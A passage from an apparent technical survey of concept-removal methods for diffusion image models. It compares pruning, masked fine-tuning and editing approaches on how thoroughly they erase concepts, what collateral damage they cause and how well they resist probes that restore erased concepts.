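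The mask did best in every row, but it left small objects such as guns visible in many pictures. ESD and concept ablation were at a disadvantage because they were designed for Stable Diffusion, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues had to adapt them. The low starting figure for art styles suggests that Black Forest Labs had already removed many styles.

The mask covers feed-forward layers and normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, and both are needed to remove the concept. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues masked only the feed-forward layers, they still found nudity in 58 per cent of pictures, only slightly less than the 64 per cent for the unmodified model. When they masked only the normalisation layers, the figure was 28 per cent. ConceptPrune prunes only feed-forward layers, so applying it directly to FLUX might work poorly.

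The choice and number of training prompts also affected the results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues kept prompts that produced similar backgrounds, so that the mask would learn to remove the concept and not the scenery. Without this selection, 28 per cent of the pictures still showed nudity, compared with 4 per cent with it. With a single training prompt, 41 per cent did, and the FID rose to 89.3.

With the full set of prompts, removing nudity raised the FID only from 40.4 to 41.3, even though the method removes whole neurons. The second term of the loss probably explains why the damage was so much smaller than in Yang and colleagues' neuron test. When the loss includes other prompts, removing a neuron that also draws brick and sand raises the loss, so training tends to keep that neuron. Removing whole neurons can therefore still work when some are shared between concepts, provided they are chosen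 carefully. Zhang, Jin and colleagues still wanted to try masking single weights, but their code could not spread the training over several graphics cards.

### Masks that choose which weights to train

Some methods use a mask without setting any weight to zero. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, apply it to the gradient $g$, so it determines which weights a training step can change:

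$$\text{pruning: } \theta_{\text{new}} = M \odot \theta \qquad\qquad \text{masked fine-tuning: } \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \text{(learning rate)} \times (M \odot g)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of the mask multiplies one weight or one gradient. A zero in the mask deletes the weight if the mask multiplies weights, and protects it from change if the mask multiplies gradients. *Sculpting Memory* is fine-tuning with a mask, like SalUn, although Zhang, Ding and colleagues discuss it as an extension of pruning.

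SalUn chooses which weights to train only once. Li, Xiao and colleagues update this choice during training because they want to remove many concepts one after another, and the weights that matter may differ between concepts. They first add up the gradients over a short warm-up, then train the half of the cross-attention weights with the largest totals. Every 100 steps, they freeze some of these weights and unfreeze others that have built up large gradients. They swap fewer weights as training goes on, which keeps the later stages stable.

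The loss has three terms. The first moves the model's prediction for the target towards its prediction for a broader category, such as "fish" for "tench" or "building" for "church". The second continues ordinary training on pictures of that category, so that the replacement stays recognisable. The third keeps the model's predictions close to those of the version saved after the previous removal, which helps stop earlier targets from returning.

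Li, Xiao and colleagues removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier still recognised the removed object in an average of 8.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 17.5 per cent when they kept the mask fixed. The figure was 22.6 per cent for SalUn and 29.7 per cent for ESD-x. It was zero for ESD-u, but only because its pictures had turned into noise. Removal clearly failed for garbage trucks, which still appeared in 41 per cent of the pictures generated from prompts for them.

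The size of the mask and the timing of its updates both affect the result:

| Setting | Removed objects still recognised |
|---|---|
| Half the cross-attention weights, updated every 100 steps | 8.4% |
| The same, updated every 50 steps | 12.0% |
| The same, updated every 400 steps | 12.5% |
| 20% sparsity, updated every 100 steps | 21.5% |
| 80% sparsity, updated every 100 steps | 11.0% |

Applying the mask to the whole U-Net removed the objects almost completely, with 0.1 per cent still recognised. But the pictures matched their prompts much less well, with CLIP similarity falling from 26.4 to 19.9. Li, Xiao and colleagues did not test ConceptPrune or P-ESD on the same ten objects, so their results do not show whether retraining or deleting the selected weights works better.

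### Removing concepts from a model that has been shrunk

A developer who wants to run a model on a phone may need to both shrink it and remove a concept. Shrinking damages the model, so the developer normally repairs it by distillation, which trains the small model to copy the original's predictions and intermediate results. Shirkavand and colleagues found that distillation helps unwanted concepts survive. Even if the photographs used for the repair contain nothing in Van Gogh's style, the small model can still learn the style from the original.

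Removing the concept after the repair damages the model again. Shirkavand and colleagues therefore combined the two stages. Their program does 20 steps of ordinary repair, then one step that steers the model away from the target, as ESD does, with a large penalty for making the repair worse. It repeats this cycle for 20,000 steps in total. They compared the result with a model that had 20,000 steps of repair first and a removal method afterwards:

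| Method | Style similarity (lower is better) | FID on COCO (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 100.0 | 22.2 |
| Repair, then ESD | 61.5 | 30.4 |
| Repair, then UCE | 65.1 | 26.6 |
| Repair, then ConceptPrune | 53.2 | 27.9 |
| Both together | 39.0 | 22.2 |

The figures cover Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, and the style score compares each model with the repaired one. Shrinking the model and removing the styles together removed more of the styles than removing them afterwards, with almost no loss in image quality. Among the methods applied afterwards, ConceptPrune removed the most, which supports the good style results in its original paper. On the I2P prompts, the combined approach was no better than the others at removing nudity. The shrunken model produced less nudity than the original even before any attempt to remove it.

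### What a mask costs and whether it can be undone

Removing a concept by pruning saves storage but does not make the model faster. The zeroed weights are few and scattered, and a graphics card multiplies by them as it would by any other number. A complete fine-tuned copy of the U-Net takes up about 1.7 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, while a mask with one bit for each of its 860 million weights takes up about 108 megabytes. P-ESD removes so few weights that a list of their positions would need only about 40 kilobytes, at four bytes per position.

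A company that runs the model on its own servers could therefore keep one original and several masks, and apply whichever ones a customer needs. Yang and colleagues list recoverable removal as an advantage. Chavhan and colleagues, by contrast, describe their removal as permanent and suggest that developers could distribute pruned models safely. Which description fits depends on who has the original weights. The mask records where the removed weights were, but not their values, so undoing the pruning exactly requires the original model or a saved list of those values.

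With Stable Diffusion, anybody can undo the pruning by restoring the public weights, as after a UCE edit. Even when the original weights are secret, the positions of the zeros help an attacker, so Zhang, Ding and colleagues advise replacing the pruned weights with small random numbers instead of zeros.

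## Checking what else the model has lost

Removing a concept almost always changes some pictures that should have stayed the same. The damage can be small for unrelated objects and much larger for concepts closely related to the target. It's easiest to miss when it affects how the model combines several things in one picture.

### Unrelated objects

Chavhan and colleagues tested retention on Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, such as churches, parachutes and French horns. They removed one class at a time, generated 500 pictures per class and ran a classifier on them:

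| Method | Removed class recognised | Other nine classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.5% | 66.9% |
| UCE | 2.7% | 80.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 1.8% | 80.4% |

ConceptPrune did best in both columns, but the table leaves out the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much damage each method did. In their UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues had reported that their unedited model scored 78.2 per cent on the other nine classes. Compared with that figure, pruning doesn't seem to have lowered the score.

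Zhang, Ding and colleagues repeated the pruning test in 2026 with twelve classes, six of them from Imagenette, and got a much worse result. Average accuracy on the retained classes fell from 93 to 80 per cent. Every removal lowered it, to 88 per cent for golf balls and 74 per cent for parachutes.

The pruned models scored about 80 per cent in both tests, so the studies disagree about the unedited model's score. That score differs mainly because the studies tested different classes. On the six classes they shared, the unedited model scored 85 and 86 per cent. The four classes that Zhang, Ding and colleagues left out had averaged only 68 per cent, largely because Stable Diffusion rarely draws a recognisable cassette player. The six they added averaged 98 per cent.

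The original table also seems to have a figure in the wrong column. Its ESD and UCE results for the removed classes match the UCE paper exactly, so they probably come from there. But the table gives ESD 77.0 per cent on the other classes after the removal of French horns, while in the UCE paper that is UCE's result and ESD scored 49.4.

Some of the pruning results are also hard to believe. The model pruned to remove golf balls reportedly averaged 98.6 per cent on the other nine classes. Even if it scored perfectly on eight of them, it must have drawn recognisable cassette players at least 87 per cent of the time, whereas Gandikota and colleagues' unedited model did so 16 per cent of the time.

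The 13-point drop is therefore the better estimate of how much the model loses with ConceptPrune, because it compares the same model on the same classes before and after pruning. However, Zhang, Ding and colleagues didn't rerun ESD or UCE, so their test can't show whether the model would have lost less with those methods.

The two studies agree more closely on everyday pictures. When Chavhan and colleagues removed artists' styles, FID on COCO captions rose from 14.5 to 16.9 with pruning, 15.9 with ESD and 15.7 with UCE. The pruned model's pictures also matched the captions less well. CLIP similarity fell from 31.3 to 29.9 with pruning but stayed at 31.3 with UCE. So even by ConceptPrune's own figures, pruning a style damages everyday pictures more than UCE does. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also measured a rise in FID with pruning, from 18.4 to 21.5.

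The most thorough removal methods can do far more damage to other concepts. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, accuracy on unrelated concepts was 75.0 per cent after UCE, slightly above ESD's 71, but only 52 to 53 per cent after gradient ascent and STEREO, the two methods that best resisted attempts to bring the target back. One would expect this if making a concept such as dogs unlikely under any input means changing layers that the model also uses to draw everything else.

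However, methods that better resist adversarial prompts don't always lose more of the model's other abilities. RECE kept 71.7 per cent, about as much as ESD, and withstood adversarial prompts much better. Lu and colleagues did not test a pruning method.

### Close relatives of the target

When Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to remove the English Springer, a breed of spaniel, they noticed that a few related dog breeds had disappeared too. Their Imagenette scores don't measure this loss, because the English Springer is the only dog among the ten classes. The removal has one of the best retention scores in their table, at 93.7 per cent.

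The loss fits the idea that concepts share neurons, and the choice of prompts probably made it worse. ConceptPrune's plain prompts for objects describe only an empty scene, so the method can remove weights that help draw any dog, as well as those specific to Springers. Using "a dog in a garden" as the plain prompt should protect many of the shared weights, but it would not protect a neuron that helps draw several breeds and fires most strongly for Springers.

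For editing and fine-tuning, Amara and colleagues measured how often CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised the concept named in the prompt:

| Concept in the prompt | Unedited | UCE | MACE | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects similar to the target | 85.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% | 65.9% | 64.3% |
| Artists similar to the target | 69.0% | 61.0% | 49.2% | 40.3% | 27.4% |
| The other half of a familiar pair | 88.5% | 86.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 64.6% |
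| The target object itself | 86.5% | 41.8% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 8.7% |

Removing a concept damages other styles more than other objects. When Amara and colleagues removed Degas, for example, the model's version of Mary Cassatt's style changed noticeably. But other objects can vanish completely. After MACE removed cats, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the landscape without the tiger.

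UCE preserves related concepts best in this test, but partly because it removes less. The target object was still recognisable in 41.8 per cent of UCE's pictures.

A picture of a tiger may be recognisable but badly drawn. Amara and colleagues used a second model, trained on human feedback, to rate pictures for visual flaws such as misplaced body parts. Removing goldfish lowered the rating (higher is better) from 84.2 to 74.6 with UCE, 72.6 with MACE and 71.9 with AdvUnlearn. UCE also had the best rating of the three when goats and locks were each removed, but the worst when cats were removed, with a fall from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of retained concepts and judged that the unedited model's pictures had better quality and fewer distortions than UCE's.

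In closed-form editing, the damage comes from overlapping embeddings, as in the two-dimensional example: an edit to "cat" also shifts the output for "tiger".

Wu and colleagues measured a similar overlap in the outputs of cross-attention layers. They examined a steering method that suppresses the cartoon character Sonic wherever a layer's output aligns with the direction that represents Sonic by more than a set threshold. That threshold caught 65 per cent of the outputs for Snoopy and missed 21 per cent of those for Sonic. The steering turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

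Fine-tuning has the same problem with overlap, and it also causes drift. Each training step adjusts weights that many concepts share, so if the loss covers only the target, small changes to other concepts can build up over the 1,000 steps of an ESD run. UCE computes its edit in a single calculation, which leaves much less room for drift.

Protecting concepts similar to the removed one helps only partly. When Amara and colleagues removed cats from a model, they added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the protected list one at a time. Pictures of these animals improved but kept some distortions, and the model gradually started generating cats again. Protecting houses, elephants and boats instead did not prevent the distortions.

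Using a closer anchor didn't reliably help either. When Amara and colleagues used "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, related pictures still came out badly.

### Several things in one picture

A model may draw a good banana and a good dog but fail when a prompt asks for both. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, looked for this kind of damage after removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their test prompts, such as one for a green banana and a brown dog, had nothing to do with nudity. One of their two benchmarks, GenEval, checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions. These are some of the results, with FID on COCO captions for comparison:

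| Method | One object correct | Two objects correct | Number correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.5% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 92.8% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 90.3% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.7% | 24.2% | 23.1% | 18.8 |
| SalUn | 32.8% | 3.5% | 9.7% | 23.0 |

The success rate for prompts with two objects fell by 23.7 per cent with UCE and 31.7 per cent with ESD. FID and the results for single objects barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed this decline.

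GenEval also tests position, such as whether one object is to the left of another. These results are less useful because the unedited model got only 3.3 per cent of the positions right, so a few pictures can produce a large percentage change.

UCE does better on the other benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. The average score over eight skills rose by 1.2 per cent after UCE, but fell by 10.5 per cent after ESD and 16.6 per cent after MACE. UCE still reduced the score for arranging objects in the picture by 21.6 per cent. ESD's largest losses were in arranging objects and in matching colours to them, with drops of 26.3 and 27.2 per cent.

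One plausible cause is that UCE, MACE and some versions of ESD change the cross-attention layers, which control which word affects which part of the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because methods that train other parts of the network can do even more damage.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested prompts as close to the target as possible. They took 200 prompts that produce nudity and had ChatGPT remove the nudity from them, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example. A question-answering model then scored how well the pictures matched the new prompts. The score fell by 1.8 per cent with UCE, 9.2 per cent with ESD, 36.6 per cent with MACE and 74.4 per cent with SalUn. MACE's FID barely reflected this drop, as it was only one point above the unedited model's.

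The damage to composition depends on a method's design as well as on how much it removes. The paper concludes that effective removal consistently harms composition, and SalUn fits that pattern. It removed nudity from every picture in the test and could hardly draw two objects together afterwards. However, ACE removed nudity from 99.5 per cent of the pictures and scored slightly better on GenEval than the unedited model. MACE removed less nudity than UCE (89.5 against 93.5 per cent) but did more damage.

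Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test any pruning methods. ConceptPrune's images have lower CLIP similarity to COCO captions, which may mean they leave out parts of the prompt, but the score doesn't show which parts. Anyone who wants to use a pruned model should run GenEval on it first.

### Many concepts at once

When Chavhan and colleagues removed several objects at once, they also measured the effect on everyday pictures:

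| Method | Removed classes recognised | FID on COCO | CLIP similarity on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 17.7 | 31.0 |
| ConceptPrune, combined masks | 7% | 17.5 | 29.9 |

Pruning is reported to retain unrelated concepts better than UCE, but the table doesn't support this. The difference of 0.2 in FID is negligible, and the CLIP similarity favours UCE. Both methods did some damage, since the unedited model had a lower FID of 14.5.

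When masks are combined, each new target zeroes more weights, and nothing restores the weights that earlier masks removed. Targets that share neurons should add fewer new zeros than unrelated ones, so removing ten dog breeds might damage the model less than removing ten unrelated objects. Chavhan and colleagues did not measure how many targets a model can lose before its other pictures get much worse.

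Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists UCE could remove before the rest of the model degraded. CLIP similarity on COCO captions was 31.3 for the unedited model, 30.1 after 100 removals, 21.1 after 500 and 16.8 after 1,000. They drew the targets and the protected artists from the same list of 1,000, so the protected list shrank as the number of targets grew and was empty at 1,000 removals. The final score therefore reflects the missing protection as well as the number of removals.

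With cartoon characters, differences between methods appear after only a few removals. Wu and colleagues removed Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then both of them and SpongeBob, and checked each time whether CLIP still recognised Pikachu:

| Method | Pikachu recognised, 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | Snoopy still recognised, 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
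| ESD-x | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 67.5% |
| ESD-u | 80.4% | 73.3% | 41.2% | 32.1% |
| UCE | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 82.9% |
| MACE | 97.9% | 97.1% | 79.2% | 62.9% |
| RECE | 99.6% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 46.2% |

UCE preserved Pikachu almost perfectly but left Snoopy recognisable in most pictures. ESD-u removed Snoopy best but had lost more than half of its Pikachus by the third removal. RECE had the best balance of the five methods, keeping Pikachu nearly intact while leaving Snoopy recognisable in less than half of the pictures.

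Removing a concept together with its synonyms can do less damage to related concepts than removing it alone. In tests by Amara and colleagues, pictures of related concepts had a flaw rating (higher is better) of 78.3 when synonyms were included, 71.9 when the concept was removed alone, and 71.4 when unrelated targets were added. A developer removing cats should therefore include "kitten" and "tabby" in the same edit, which also covers prompts that use those words instead of "cat".

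### One removal after another

Requests to remove concepts rarely arrive all at once. A company may have to remove a character in March and a painter in June. Repeating a method designed for a single removal can ruin the model.

When Gandikota and colleagues prepared their comparison with fine-tuning, they found that ESD did more damage if they gave each artist a separate run of 1,000 steps. They instead trained it on randomly chosen artists for 1,000 steps in total. Concept ablation also deteriorated beyond 1,000 steps, so they stopped it there.

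In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) tested sequences of ten removals from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and averaged the results over five orders. The targets included Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples, golf balls and Van Gogh's style. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the requested concept, and the unedited model scored 89 per cent.

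| Method | Related concepts, after 1 removal | After 10 | Unrelated concepts, after 1 removal | After 10 | Targets absent, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 55% | 9% | 77% | 8% | 96% |
| UCE | 65% | 8% | 39% | 5% | 96% |
| MACE | 69% | 3% | 83% | 2% | 97% |
| Concept ablation | 73% | 34% | 84% | 34% | 90% |
| *Sculpting Memory* | 70% | 58% | 84% | 67% | 73% |
| LACU | 84% | 72% | 89% | 87% | 90% |

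ESD-x, UCE and MACE seem to remove the targets very well, but after ten removals the models can hardly generate anything else either. Without the retention columns, these methods would look like the best in the table. *Sculpting Memory*, which uses a changing mask to choose the weights it trains, retained far more, but its targets reappeared in about a quarter of the images.

UCE's 39 per cent on unrelated concepts after a single removal is surprising, given how well it did in the tests by Lu and colleagues and Amara and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also got a bad result with UCE. After removing nudity, they measured an FID of 72.0 between the edited and unedited models' pictures, while the UCE paper reports 1.8 for the same kind of comparison. UCE's results evidently depend heavily on the settings, and the protected list is a likely cause of the differences.

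George and colleagues' own method, LACU, is a form of fine-tuning designed to keep each change small. Most methods map every prompt about a target concept to the same anchor, but LACU gives each prompt its own replacement. For example, an Apple logo on a laptop becomes another technology company's logo, while a sliced apple on a cutting board becomes another red fruit.

A language model suggests ten replacements for each prompt, and LACU chooses the one that the diffusion model already treats most similarly. For two prompts $p$ and $q$, it calculates

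$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\epsilon_\theta(z_k, p, t_k) - \epsilon_\theta(z_k, q, t_k)\|^2$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are noisy inputs at steps $t_1, \dots, t_K$. A small $d$ means that the network predicts nearly the same noise for both prompts, so it needs to change little to treat one like the other. LACU repeats the calculation before every removal because each removal changes the distances.

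LACU uses the same formula to find the ten retained concepts closest to the target, and trains the model to keep its old predictions for them. It also penalizes changes to the weights to limit drift.

George and colleagues tested these parts separately. The table shows retention after ten removals:

| Version of LACU | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74% | 87% |
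| Without the weight penalty | 61% | 85% |
| Without training on neighbours | 39% | 78% |
| With CLIP similarity instead of $d$ | 61% | 78% |
| With fixed anchors | 41% | 55% |

Training on neighbours did most to protect related concepts. The penalty alone keeps all the weights near their old values but doesn't specifically protect the concepts most at risk. The results with CLIP show that two prompts can have similar meanings and still produce different predictions from the diffusion model.

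Each removal takes about an hour on three H100 graphics cards, compared with seconds for UCE, and the program has to keep a second copy of the model in memory.

A developer who has kept the original weights can use UCE or ConceptPrune without building one removal on top of another. For each new request, UCE can start again from those weights and calculate a single edit for all the targets so far. ConceptPrune can make every mask from the original model and combine them, so the order of the requests doesn't matter. The damage then depends on the number of targets and how much they overlap, not on accumulated drift. ESD could also start again, but it would have to repeat the training for every target each time.

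George and colleagues did not test combined masks or restarts. They point out that ten removals are few, because a deployed model may need hundreds or thousands over its lifetime.

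## Checking whether other inputs bring the concept back

A tester can keep the edited weights fixed and change the prompt, the embeddings of its words, the starting noise, or a partial image the model has to complete. Each test assumes a certain kind of access, and its result matters only where users have that access.

| Test | Access it assumes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made adversarial prompts | A prompt box | Whether prompts found on another model restore the concept |
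| Adversarial prompt search | The edited model's weights | Whether a search of limited length finds a prompt that restores it |
| Learned embedding | The weights, example pictures and a way to enter a vector | Whether an input that matches no real word restores it |
| Inpainting | A service that accepts pictures | Whether the model can fill a gap in a picture of the concept |
| Diffusion completion | The original model and control of the edited model's intermediate images | Whether the edited model can finish a picture that the original began |
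| Added noise | Control of the denoising steps | Whether random detours lead back to the concept |
| Text-free inversion | The weights, example pictures and control of the starting noise | Whether the model can draw the concept without a prompt |

### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues put seven removal methods through most of these tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They removed thirteen concepts one at a time: the ten Imagenette objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. For the objects, a classifier recognised the removed concept in these shares of the images:

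| Method | Ordinary prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
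| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

All seven methods appear to remove concepts almost perfectly when tested with ordinary prompts. Their results differ most clearly when the input is a learned embedding, a new word vector that the tester trains for 3,000 steps on 100 pictures of the concept. With this vector as input, the model edited with UCE generated the removed object in 71.2 per cent of images.

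RECE shows most clearly that a method can withstand one probe and fail another. It calculates embeddings that would restore the concept and removes them, which made adversarial prompt search much less successful than against UCE. But other embeddings, found by training, still restored the concept more than half the time.

People also use learned embeddings to make a model draw things it has no word for, so the 100 pictures may have taught the model the concept again. The gradient ascent result is evidence against this. The same training restored the object in only 0.6 per cent of images, so an embedding cannot make just any network draw a church or a golf ball. But gradient ascent also does a lot of general damage, so a better control would be an intact model that had never learned the concept.

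In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first few denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. STEREO's model completed the removed object in 3.2 per cent of images when the original ran five steps, and in 21.2 per cent when it ran ten. After ten steps the outline of the object may already be there, so the concept's return may be partly due to the original model.

To test inpainting, Lu and colleagues covered the centre of each picture with a white square and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the removed object in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, compared with 78 per cent for the unmodified model. These figures are limited evidence that the edited model restored the object, because the square covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier also saw the parts of the object left uncovered. CLIP similarity inside the square is a better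 measure, and it fell from 29.5 for the unmodified model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted learned embeddings, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

The noise test adds extra random noise after each denoising step. It generates 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise and keeps the one that CLIP scores as closest to the concept, so its success rates are for the best of 24 attempts. An ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step, which anyone running the model can choose, had already brought the object back in 18 per cent of images for UCE and 14 per cent for ESD-u. The full test raised these rates to 22 and 28 per cent, so the ordinary sampler accounted for most of the effect on UCE.

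Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise always gives the concept some chance of returning. But the proof assumes that the edited model still contains traces of the concept, which is what the test is meant to check, and the chance could be too small to matter.

In the probes, UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance methods, gradient ascent behaves like a destruction method, and task vectors and STEREO fall somewhere in between. The images that replace the target fit this pattern. As the removal gets stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors converge on one replacement, while ESD's replacements stay varied. The comparison is limited because Lu and colleagues tested no pruning method and trained ESD for 200 steps instead of the 1,000 its designers used, which may have made the removed concept easier to bring back.

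### Drawing the concept without a prompt

The hardest test for a method that breaks the link between words and pictures should be one that uses no words. *TINA+* (2026) searches for starting noise that makes an edited model generate the concept without a prompt. Its tests on churches included the removal methods Scissorhands, AdvUnlearn and STEREO. Three kinds of adversarial prompt restored the church in at most 2 per cent of cases for each method, while *TINA+* restored it in 90, 92 and 78 per cent respectively. Averaged over eight methods, its success rate ranged from 75 to 90 per cent across four objects.

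Xiang and colleagues got similar results for people. After STEREO had removed Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4, six attacks with prompts or embeddings never brought her back, but text-free inversion did in 94 per cent of cases. With their own removal method, VisualErase, it did in 6 per cent. The two papers share most of their authors, so largely the same people developed the probe and VisualErase.

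This probe starts its search from a picture of the concept, and the noise it finds may carry much of that picture. If so, a high recovery rate would partly measure how well the noise stores the picture. VisualErase's low rates show that a model can fail to turn such noise back into the concept, but nobody has reported how often a model that never learned the concept would succeed.

Xiang and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately. When they trained only the model's predictions for prompts about Van Gogh, text-free inversion still restored his style in 66 per cent of cases. When they trained only the predictions made without a prompt, the rate was 2 per cent. When they used the complete loss but changed only the cross-attention keys and values, the matrices that UCE edits, the rate was 46 per cent. When they changed only self-attention, inversion never restored the style,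 but adversarial prompts did in 6 per cent of cases.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, using a version of diffusion completion. They tested eight methods, mainly on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. After nudity was removed, AdvUnlearn resisted all three prompt attacks better than ESD but scored slightly worse on one of the two measures of whether the network could still reconstruct the concept. Their own method did far better on both measures, but it uses signals from this kind of audit during training.

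Their results for objects are harder to use because removing ten objects at once mostly failed. After STEREO, a classifier still recognised the objects in 72 per cent of images from ordinary prompts. One of the attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time, a lower rate than for ordinary prompts. Because the objects were still mostly present, the attack success rates are weak evidence of whether an attack can bring back a removed object.

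Even ordinary starting noise affects the result. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, removed explicit content from SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, and tested it with 200 prompts. With one random seed per prompt, the ESD model failed on 32 images, or 16 per cent. With 20 seeds per prompt, it failed on 20 per cent of 4,000 images. The number of seeds can also reverse a comparison. A hardened version of another method, AGE, looked 15 per cent worse than the standard one with a single seed, a difference of two images, but 18 per cent better with 20.

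### Adversarial prompts against pruned models

The evidence for pruning comes mostly from the two papers that introduced ConceptPrune and P-ESD. Both papers used UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a few word fragments to add to a prompt and needs the edited model's weights to guide the search.

Chavhan and colleagues found that ConceptPrune resisted the attack best, but the attack still restored nudity in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for ESD and 93.2 per cent for UCE. ConceptPrune did much better on Van Gogh's style. The attack made Van Gogh the classifier's top prediction in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for ESD and 94 per cent for UCE.

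ConceptPrune also tests ready-made prompts, which need no access to the weights. With the MMA-Diffusion prompts, its model produced 95.6 per cent fewer nude images than the unmodified model, compared with 87.3 per cent fewer for ESD and 63.3 per cent fewer for UCE. With the Ring-A-Bell prompts, the reductions were 85.2 per cent for ConceptPrune, 52.8 per cent for ESD and 67.6 per cent for UCE. For a hosted service, these figures are more relevant than the 64.8 per cent.

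Yang and colleagues report a larger advantage. Under the same attack, nudity stayed removed in 86 per cent of cases for P-ESD, 40 per cent for ESD and 14 per cent for UCE. A second prompt search, P4D, gave almost the same results (82, 39 and 13 per cent).

Some of these failures happened without the attack. Even without it, UCE removed nudity for only 60 per cent of the test prompts, ESD for 80 per cent and P-ESD for 95 per cent. Assuming that every prompt that failed without the attack also failed with it, removal still worked under attack for about 23 per cent of the prompts where UCE had originally succeeded, 50 per cent for ESD and 91 per cent for P-ESD. The methods rank in the same order, and P-ESD still leads ESD by a wide margin.

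For objects the advantage mostly disappears. The table gives the attack success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk in both papers, with Yang and colleagues' removal rates subtracted from 100:

| Object | ESD (Chavhan and colleagues) | UCE | ConceptPrune | ESD (Yang and colleagues) | UCE | P-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 60% | 68% | 22% | 42% | 26% | 36% |
| Parachute | 54% | 43% | 34% | 36% | 16% | 20% |
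| Tench | 36% | 22% | 10% | 22% | 4% | 8% |
| Garbage truck | 24% | 38% | 0% | 10% | 16% | 14% |

P-ESD beat UCE only on garbage trucks. Under the P4D attack, the two had the same average score. ConceptPrune beat UCE on all four objects, but UCE did much worse in Chavhan and colleagues' tests than in Yang and colleagues'. After UCE had removed churches, Chavhan and colleagues' attacks brought them back 68 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for Yang and colleagues.

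In all eight comparisons, Chavhan and colleagues' attack on ESD or UCE succeeded more often than Yang and colleagues' did, by 14 to 42 points. Chavhan and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Yang and colleagues used 1.4. ConceptPrune's 22 per cent on churches therefore can't be compared with P-ESD's 36 per cent, and ConceptPrune's result may well be better by more than the difference between those figures.

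### Does a zeroed weight pass nothing on?

Yang and colleagues argue that pruning should resist attacks because no prompt can send a signal through a weight that has been set to zero. Fine-tuning makes the neurons that respond to the concept less active but leaves their connections in place, so a clever prompt can reactivate them.

To support the first half of this, they looked for the neurons that ESD had quietened. For each neuron they compared its activations $z$ in the original and the fine-tuned model, given an ordinary prompt $c$ about the concept:

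$$\rho = \|z_{\text{original}}(c)\|_1 - \|z_{\text{ESD}}(c)\|_1$$

The bars mean the sum of absolute values over the picture. The five neurons in each layer with the largest average $\rho$ count as concept neurons. The next step was to measure how much an adversarial prompt changed each neuron in the fine-tuned model:

$$\delta = \|z_{\text{ESD}}(c) - z_{\text{ESD}}(c_{\text{adversarial}})\|_1$$

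Concept neurons had a higher $\delta$ than other neurons for nudity, Van Gogh and churches. After P-ESD, $\delta$ was lower than after ESD.

This result fits the explanation, but we'd expect it even if the explanation were wrong. A neuron that fires when the model draws a church will fire again whenever an attack restores the church, however the attack works. And if attacks on P-ESD fail more often, its concept neurons will be less active for that reason alone. The paper's test of removing whole neurons after ESD is better evidence. It also made the model harder to attack, which suggests that those neurons matter.

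The second half of the explanation is true of a single connection but not of a layer. In the earlier three-weight example of ConceptPrune, zeroing the second weight raised the row's output for the target prompt from 0.5 to 1.3. Now suppose another prompt lowers the first neuron from 2 to 0.4:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.5$$

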